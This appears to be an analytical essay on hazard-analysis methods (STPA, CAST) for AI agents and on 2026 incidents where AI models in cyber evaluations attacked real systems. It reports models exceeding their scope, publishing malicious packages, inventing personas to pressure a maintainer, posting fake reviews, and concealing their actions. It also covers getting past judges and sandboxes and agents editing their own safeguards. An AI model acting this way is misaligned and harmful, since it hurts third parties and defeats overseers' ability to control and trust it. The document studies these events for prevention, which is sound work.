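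An agent's disobedience is also hard to interpret. In the worked example, an intelligence agency has an AI agent read terrorism suspects' chats and flag any that point to a bomb plot, based on a list of words its controllers chose. In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict a plot better than the listed words and starts to use those instead. In another, training has led the agent to value privacy so highly that it won't flag chats when a flag would identify the people in them. In both, the controllers see unflagged chats that contain the listed words. Ordering the agent back to the list is a sensible response in the second scenario, but in the first it makes the agent worse at finding bomb plots. Leveson and Thomas allow for a pilot who rightly ignores an instruction. A pilot can explain the decision, but controllers who doubt an agent's goals can't simply accept its explanation.

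Barrett and colleagues made up the agency in their example and applied their own table to it, so the example shows that the table is usable but not that it finds dangers other analysts would miss. They did not compare the table with any other method. The framework does not cover alignment (how to give an AI the intended goals), people who subvert the controls, collusion between AI agents, or systems in which an AI is itself the controller.

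Barrett and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the framework would work for an AI that surpasses humans, and point out that there can't yet be any evidence. They see some hope in chief executives' ability to control organisations that know far more than any one person, though they grant that an AI's speed and capacity for large-scale deception may make it a different problem. They suggest that if nobody could build an effective control structure for such an AI, trying to draw one might at least persuade its designers not to build the AI.

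### An adversary supplied in advance

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considers an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for research involving confidential code. Mylius started from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch comes from AI control, a field in which researchers design safeguards meant to work even if the AI tries to get round them.

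Mylius's control structure has 14 entities, including the agent, the programs and people that check its work, and the internet, which lies outside the system boundary. Mylius identifies six losses and 18 hazards, of which the paper prints four, then traces four unsafe control actions to one loss scenario each. Mylius chose them to show a range and doesn't claim they matter most.

The causes fall into five types: human, organisational, operational, technical and feedback. Some causes do not depend on the agent's goals, such as a bug in the function that should erase the agent's memory between tasks (a technical cause) or the lack of a check that the erasure worked (a feedback cause).

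The agent's goals matter little in the organisational scenario either. The security team detects an attempt to send confidential code out of the company, but delays shutting the agent down because an important research project depends on it. Mylius gives four reasons for the delay. The company's commercial goals conflict with its security rules, and the team believes that letting the agent finish under closer watch is safe enough. Security staff also lack the authority to insist when research managers resist, and decision-makers underestimate the harm a leak would cause. The agent keeps working and the code gets out. More accurate detection would not have helped, because the team had already detected the attempt.

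This scenario is good evidence for including the upper levels of an organisation in the analysis, as STPA does, because an analyst who studied only the agent would not have found it. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was not a demanding baseline for comparison.

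Mylius's analysis starts with the adversary already identified. It assumes that somebody has written a threat model and takes the hazards from it, and one box in the control structure is labeled "Untrusted Agent". Young and Leveson recommended the reverse order, in which attackers come last. Starting with the adversary also changes the hazards. All four that Mylius lists describe something the agent does, such as transmitting sensitive data to outsiders or installing a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Leveson and Thomas would want a hazard to be a state of the system, for example that confidential code can leave the company without anybody's approval, which would also cover leaks caused by a careless engineer.

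Mylius discusses objections that companies might raise, such as cost, lack of expertise and the subjectivity of a qualitative method. The best evidence on cost is a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it provides little evidence about agents with goals. Mylius recommends a trial on a real AI system, using information from its developers.

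### A shutdown command that comes too late

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. A software engineer instructs the agent, sets its permissions and can stop it. A safety and security team can also stop it or replace its output. The agent writes code and runs commands that change the company's shared codebase. It is therefore both a controlled process and a controller of the codebase, like the flight crew in an airliner's control structure.

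Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the fictional company's safeguards from laws, research on AI control and what AI developers have published. They identified eight hazards and found 22 ways in which the seven control actions they examined could be unsafe. A language model then wrote about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers checked these, and a second copy of the model sorted them into about thirty general types.

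In the unsafe control action that they discuss most fully, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced dangerous output. The company's decision procedure may have delayed the team after it saw the problem, or the warning may have waited in a queue. According to the sources, a human may review a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends, while some agents work alone for hours or days. By the time the command arrives, an automated process may already have picked up the harmful code and passed it on. Harm can therefore occur even when the team gives the right command, the switch works and the agent doesn't resist.

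Carlucci and colleagues knew Mylius's work, so the two analyses are not independent, but one attributes the delay to slow procedures and the other to commercial pressure. A second method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), looks for gaps in documents that describe how an organisation intends to control something, and it suggests a further cause. In the published material, an executive may authorise a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody is named as responsible for pausing or restricting it. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have assigned the job without announcing it.

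The constraint derived from the timing problem is that detection and intervention must take less time than the agent needs for any action that affects safety. If they take longer, the system must slow the agent down or hold its output until the reviewers catch up, so the constraint does not rely on a faster team. This would work equally well on a careless agent and a hostile one, provided that all the agent's output passes through the point where the system holds it.

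Treating the agent as a controller should also let an analyst ask why it would give an unsafe command. The analysis lists unsafe commands that include code with backdoors and commands that exceed the agent's task, but it attributes them to mistakes. The agent runs excessive commands because it misunderstood the scope of its task or relied on information from the wrong context, and the only cause given for harmful code is too much trust in work that went well before. The closest example to an agent with its own goals is one whose training has led it to put finishing a task above stopping when told to. The list also includes a backdoor that the agent adds because it serves the agent's purposes, but the analysis gives no matching cause.

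The gap comes from how STPA was applied rather than from STPA itself, because Thomas's first class of scenario has room for such a cause. Using a language model to propose scenarios may partly explain the gap. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider, and they describe the result as a set of candidates. They did not rank the hazards or confirm that any occurs in a real company, because both would require internal data. They add that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure from the same sources.

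### Tests that the agent helped to write

One of the eight hazards has no close counterpart on an aircraft. Carlucci and colleagues define it as a state in which the system influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data that people use to evaluate it.

This can happen unintentionally. A coding agent writes code, tests and documentation, and reviewers accept them into the codebase. When it starts its next task, the agent reads the codebase to see how things are done. After some months, much of what reviewers and automatic checks treat as normal is the agent's own work. If the agent consistently makes a certain kind of error, the tests that should catch it may contain the same error.

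Carlucci and colleagues found this cycle with a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which analysts use to look for accidents that arise when small, ordinary variations in how people and machines work happen to combine, although no single part has failed. They also found that if the agent is replaced overnight with a more capable version, the company's monitors are still tuned to the old one.

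FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions and that nobody is optimising against the controls. Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent which adapted strategically to its monitoring would break this assumption. Their four patterns of gradual decline would occur even with a well-meaning agent. An agent with its own goals would make the same weaknesses more dangerous because, as in the ledger example, it could affect the tests that matter to it, whereas a well-meaning agent's bias ends up in some of the tests by chance.

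The constraints require people to establish the criteria, tools and training data independently of the system they evaluate. If that fails, they must detect the contamination, stop using the affected tests and repeat every safety assessment that relied on them. These rules are sensible, but following them requires knowing which tests the agent influenced. In a codebase the agent has worked in for a year, even a test written by a human may imitate the agent's work.

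### From a requirement to a gate

An STPA constraint such as "The agent must have only the permissions it needs" states what should be true but does not make it true. If the agent has its own goals, something other than the agent has to enforce the constraint. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which considers whether STAMP can carry over to AI, argues that a more detailed analysis increases the risk that people mistake passing it for having a safe system.

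Work on agents that use tools goes furthest towards enforcement. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) examine a large language model (LLM) agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though nobody has attacked the system and each tool has worked correctly.

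Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA. They listed the people whom the agent affects, what each of them values and the losses that would follow if the agent violated those values. From these they derived requirements, for instance that notifications contain only essential details. Then they added a step that STPA leaves to the engineers and turned each requirement into a rule that a program can check:

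- No email may contain data that is private to somebody other than its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee once.

A separate program would intercept each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. It would block some, require others, let harmless ones through and ask the user about the rest. Doshi and colleagues insist that the program be separate because they don't want to rely on the agent to follow rules.

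Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a tool that searches a mathematical model for every sequence of events up to a certain length. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were left out but none when they were included, and ordinary rescheduling still worked under the rules. The result applies to the model, because they had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules. It also depends on labels that mark data as private, which in an open market would come from unvetted tool makers. They restrict the approach to agents with one narrow task, since people can't state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

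In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, treating the model as one of the controllers. They derived 29 principles and linked each to the code that enforces it, so a reviewer can quickly see whether a constraint is enforced. One rule stops the tool from emailing a report while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

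Their study also shows how enforcement differs from instruction. When they gave the model 21 of the principles as instructions, its average safety score on a set of adversarial prompts rose by 79 percent. This improves the model's usual behavior, but the model can still depart from its instructions, whereas the tool will not send the email. The dangers they considered were invented safety standards, missing records and changed versions of the model, which are errors rather than results of a hidden aim.

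The same is largely true where analysts have used STPA-Sec itself. *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec* (Harguess, 2025) applies it to an AI system that advises human decision-makers. The unsafe control actions include outputs that skip validation, feedback that arrives too late and interfaces that erode the operators' trust. Better feedback and human supervision are reasonable remedies for these, but they would do less against an adviser that understood the situation and recommended whatever served its own goals.

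### What a gate can guarantee

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate (a program that checks each action before it happens) can enforce. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules.

| Rule | What the gate must know | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one recipient never exceed a daily limit | The running total and the date | No breach, whatever the agent proposes |
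| The agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission | Whether the user has withdrawn it | No breach, whatever the agent proposes |
| No personal information goes to an unapproved recipient | Whether a text contains personal information | Only a rate of error, because something has to judge the text |

For the first two rules, Ray's proof covers every possible sequence of proposals without assuming anything about why the agent makes them, so considering an opponent's intent would add nothing to the analysis.

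The guarantee covers only rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment. It doesn't cover "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still arrive, and the gate can't take back a payment it has let through.

The gate has a wider limitation because it acts on what an agent tries to do, while two of STPA's four forms of unsafe command concern something the agent fails to do or stops doing.

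| How the command is unsafe | Calendar example | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent moves a meeting and tells nobody | Hold back the agent's other actions, but not write the email |
| Given | The email mentions a private appointment | Block the email |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces a change before making it | Block the email until the change is made, but not hurry a late one |
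| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The agent sends reminders for a week, or stops after the first attendee | Cut off the surplus, but not continue what the agent has abandoned |

The brake-saving program caused harm by releasing the brakes too soon, so a gate on its commands could not have kept the aircraft braking. Another controller has to be able to supply the missing action, as the crew could through the direct hydraulic line. In the calendar example, an ordinary program could notify the attendees whenever an event changes, so nobody would need to rely on the agent to do it.

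For the rule about personal information, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Ray tested 23 of them on instructions from a standard security test for agents. When Ray set the thresholds to miss no more than one violation in twenty, every judge blocked everything, partly because only 35 violations were available for choosing the thresholds. Adding to the text a short phrase that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Error rates measured on ordinary violations therefore don't apply to an adversary, just as the auditors' 0.2 did not apply to the dishonest clerk.

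Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically in every test without a gate, but after the first block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. In Ray's experiments, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. These attacks came from text planted by outsiders, so the results apply to misled agents, and a misaligned agent might respond to a block differently.

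Agents look for other routes when something blocks them. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements in which enforcement stopped up to 94 percent of individually unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some made up user identifiers to pass a check, and others found a different unsafe way to do what enforcement had just blocked. Trying to finish the assigned task was enough to cause this behavior, without any hidden goal.

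### What lies outside the gate

An agent with its own goals has authority that somebody deliberately gave it. Carlucci and colleagues list excess permissions as a hazard and require the company to limit the agent to what its current task needs. A gate can precisely enforce that limit when the permission concerns a named file or a sum of money. But even with the fewest permissions it needs, a payment agent can still choose whom to pay, and a coding agent that can write good code can also write bad code. The remaining danger is that the agent will misuse this discretion, and detecting misuse takes judgement.

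The agent also produces much of the feedback its controllers receive. Carlucci and colleagues give a mild example, in which an agent submits code with an explanation. Reviewers who read both tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of asking what else the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think even a careful reviewer would do this. An agent with its own aim would have a reason to write explanations that keep reviewers from asking what else the code does.

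Part of this problem has an exact solution. A gate can record every action that passes through it, and because the agent does not write that record, it gives reviewers independent information about the agent's conduct, just as the feeling of deceleration gives a pilot independent information about the aircraft. Reviewers could also read the code before they read the explanation. But they cannot learn from either measure what the agent was trying to achieve. The analysts' constraint that humans must have access to unfiltered monitoring data is easy to satisfy formally, but a busy agent generates far more data than a team can read.

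Finally, the agent may have access to its own safeguards. According to the published material that Carlucci and colleagues used, internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their safeguards and are technically capable of trying to change the safeguards. Ray's guarantees hold for a gate that runs as its designers wrote it, so they no longer apply if the agent can edit the gate. Similarly, the broadcaster's tests did not apply to a decoder with a different chip.

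Engineers can state the constraint for this danger more precisely than for any other that comes with an agent's goals. "The agent may not change these files" requires no judgement about the content of the change or the agent's reasons, and a program outside the agent's permissions can enforce it. But it is hard to list everything that program depends on, including the software that builds and installs it, the accounts that can override it and the data labels it reads. A company has to choose between having its agents maintain that software and keeping the guarantee. It faces a similar choice about letting language models write the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that when they do, the trusted part of a system becomes probabilistic, since nobody can guarantee that a model's rules will grant only the permissions a task needs.

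## A test on real events: AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which Nourian and Madnick applied to Stuxnet, works backwards from a loss. For each controller, from the operator up to senior management, the investigator asks which unsafe commands they gave or necessary ones they withheld, what they believed at the time, and what feedback would have corrected that belief.

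*Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze cyber attacks on cyber-physical systems*, Whyte's 2017 master's thesis at MIT, studies two well-publicised attacks on computer-controlled equipment. Whyte traced both with the models that security analysts normally use to reconstruct an intrusion, then analysed one again with CAST. By Whyte's account, CAST gave deeper insight into why the attack succeeded. One resulting recommendation was to add a security operations centre with clearly assigned roles. The same person did both analyses, so the comparison is weak evidence for the method, but the recommendation shows that CAST leads investigators to look at the organisation as well as the intruder.

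In 2026 several organisations had to explain attacks carried out by AI agents they had started. The CAST analysis of those events below is the author's own and relies on what the organisations have published about their own failures. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the main case separately.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

Before releasing a Claude model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations instead. An outside partner had built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection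 open.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to give up, could not, and later entered a machine that belonged to an unrelated third party.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it copied users' data and deleted an account.
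- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It broke into an unrelated system while looking for a substitute, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

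### What each controller believed

The loss is unauthorised access to other people's systems, and in one case the destruction of data. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to be attacked. This situation was dangerous before any model acted on it, and it would also have been dangerous with an overeager human tester in place of the model.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
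|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | Started the runs with the connection open and let them continue, in one case for about 34 hours | The environment is sealed | A check of every route to the internet, and live monitoring |
| The evaluation partner | Supplied an environment with an open connection | The environment is sealed | The same check |
| The Claude models | Attacked systems outside the exercise | The systems are simulated, or the exercise includes them | A statement of which systems were in scope |

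Some of the missing feedback took months to arrive. Anthropic found the January incident in August. It had found the other three in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case and Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs. The first two victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything.

The Opus 4.6 run failed in a different way. The model issued the right command, to give up, eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. This is Thomas's third class of scenario, in which the controller acts safely but the process receives something else.

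CAST also covers the levels above the test team. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included deliberately impossible tasks, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Training for the second left these tasks out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. Its alignment scores were slightly worse, but within the variation Anthropic had seen before, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake. No test before release had included an exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution, so Anthropic lacked feedback that might have prevented the mistake.

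The analysis so far needs no adversary. The controllers had false process models, as the Mars Polar Lander did, and the remedies are better checks and better instructions. Anthropic reached much the same view in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). In September the company largely withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

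### Errors that all pointed the same way

Anthropic now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Both are clearest in the Mythos 5 run.

Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly written that the system was real in about 1 percent of its steps. The information reaching the model was therefore mostly good enough, and the problem was what the model did with it.

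The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the site was real. With that evidence, the model mentioned that the site might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 percent of replays.

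The mistakes Mythos 5 made favoured finishing the task, whereas a faulty sensor can err in either direction. That makes them more like the dishonest clerk's false entry than the honest bookkeeper's slip, although there is no sign that anybody planned them. Engineers can correct a faulty sensor by adding a second one, but extra evidence does little good when the controller interprets that evidence, too, in favour of finishing the task.

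The other models' errors were more ordinary. Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to be attacked. Evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The research model was biased too, but when Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, in every replay it used the command within four turns of losing its target.

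These measurements are limited because Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results, and because the replays begin partway through runs in which the model had already started to misbehave. The process models in the table are also less certain than they would be for a human operator. Investigators can question a model as they would a pilot, but Mythos 5's answers changed with the conditions. It admitted possible real-world harm in 13 percent of answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read. Analysts using CAST try to establish what the controller believed, and there may be no single answer for Mythos 5.

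Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in the criminology study *Deviant Machines*, deliberately set aside the question of belief. Citing Leveson, they argue that the year's incidents arose from constraints that nobody had enforced across the organisation, the technology and the outside controls, "rather than from an inherent property of the agent". This is a sound guide to prevention but an incomplete explanation, because different models behave very differently in the same setting.

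### The case with the connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a similar exercise between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

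In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. Another member of the public, also suspicious, opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no resulting harm, but adds that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented harm.

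The agent's conduct after the refusal matters most for the analysis. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), quoting the institute's technical report, reports that one of the agent's accounts denied that the code was harmful. A second account, posing as an independent reviewer, then posted that it had found nothing wrong. The agent planned the delay between the two posts so that they would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents.

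CAST identifies several ordinary causes here too. In some runs a fault in the prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, though it behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were complete. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough, much as the staff at Moerdijk had relied on old tests of a catalyst that had since changed. AISI's general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

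Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They rebuilt the moment before the model submitted its code, using simulated responses so that nothing could reach the internet, and edited the model's notes on its earlier work. The edits added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly said that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample. After they added a section headed "do not attack", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

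Six of the seven models tested this way, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newest Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain their low rates. When Mythos 5 held back, it usually cited a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 usually said that the target was out of scope.

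According to DHInsights, another company, Meta, disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also refer to incidents involving Google's models.

### Which position fits

For the organisations whose systems they entered, the agents were ordinary outsiders, and the usual defences against outsiders applied whatever the agents' reasons. The maintainer could see that the code was malicious without knowing that the contributor was a program.

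For Anthropic and AISI, which had deployed the agents, the first three positions from the aircraft example don't fit. No stranger had altered the surroundings or forged a message, and nobody had captured a component. Authentication and a fresh installation would not have helped, because these were the approved models. The remaining possibilities are a component with its own aim or no adversary at all.

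| Agent | Best reading | Safeguard that this reading suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Faulty controller | A command for giving up that works |
| Opus 4.7 | Faulty controller | A statement of which systems are in scope |
| Research model | Faulty controller, biased towards the task | A way to give up without penalty |
| Mythos 5 at Anthropic | Component with its own aim | A monitor that doesn't rely on the model's reasons |
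| Mythos 5 at AISI | Component with its own aim | Limits on whom the agent can contact, and reviewers whose identity somebody has checked |

A component belongs in the fourth position when correct information and a clear prohibition do not reliably change its commands, and Mythos 5 often behaved that way. "Its own aim" may sound too strong for Mythos 5, since Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and Järviniemi and colleagues also think the motive was to finish it, but the brake-saving program got its aim from training too. The case for the fourth position is stronger at AISI, because the agent there fabricated feedback for the people checking its work.

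### Where the two readings lead to different safeguards

Isolation is the most important safeguard under both readings. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. As Young and Leveson would have predicted, this safeguard acts on the state of the system and requires no theory about the agent.

Checking the isolation's configuration before each run is enough if the agent is only faulty, but if it might be an adversary, someone has to try to break the isolation first. OpenAI's case shows why. Its agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes a test of the isolation.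 Before an evaluation, testers instruct the model to try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision.

Other measures in the same document suit a faulty controller. Testers should confirm that each task has a solution. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim about the environment can be false. These measures would probably have been enough for Opus 4.7. They are weaker against Mythos 5, which stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the scope came last in its input, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

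The two readings differ most on monitoring. An investigator who suspects only a mistake will want to read the controller's reasoning, since the mistake should show up there. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the model's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because the reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. An analyst who had treated the model as an adversary would have predicted this, since the monitor was relying on the suspect's own account. But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and put it into words.

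The readings also call for different responses after a safeguard blocks an action. Anthropic's filter for everyday coding work refuses the action and lets the agent choose another. It would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, and in a limited number of replays the model often tried to get around the refusal with a similar action, which the filter also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a refusal. A refusal therefore gives a faulty controller useful information, but an adversary can use it to decide what to try next. The classifier that Anthropic built for its evaluations after July ends the task at the first flagged attempt to escape and alerts a person.

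Models can also work around blocks during ordinary tasks, not only in exercises in attacking computers. Anthropic simulated software and data work in which a model could not finish its task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 60 percent of runs and Opus 5 in about 15 percent, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a similar finding by an independent laboratory. Its agents had only ordinary data to retrieve, but they began probing the providers' sites for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. Their behaviour puts these agents in the fourth position, though a clearer way to report failure might have stopped many of them.
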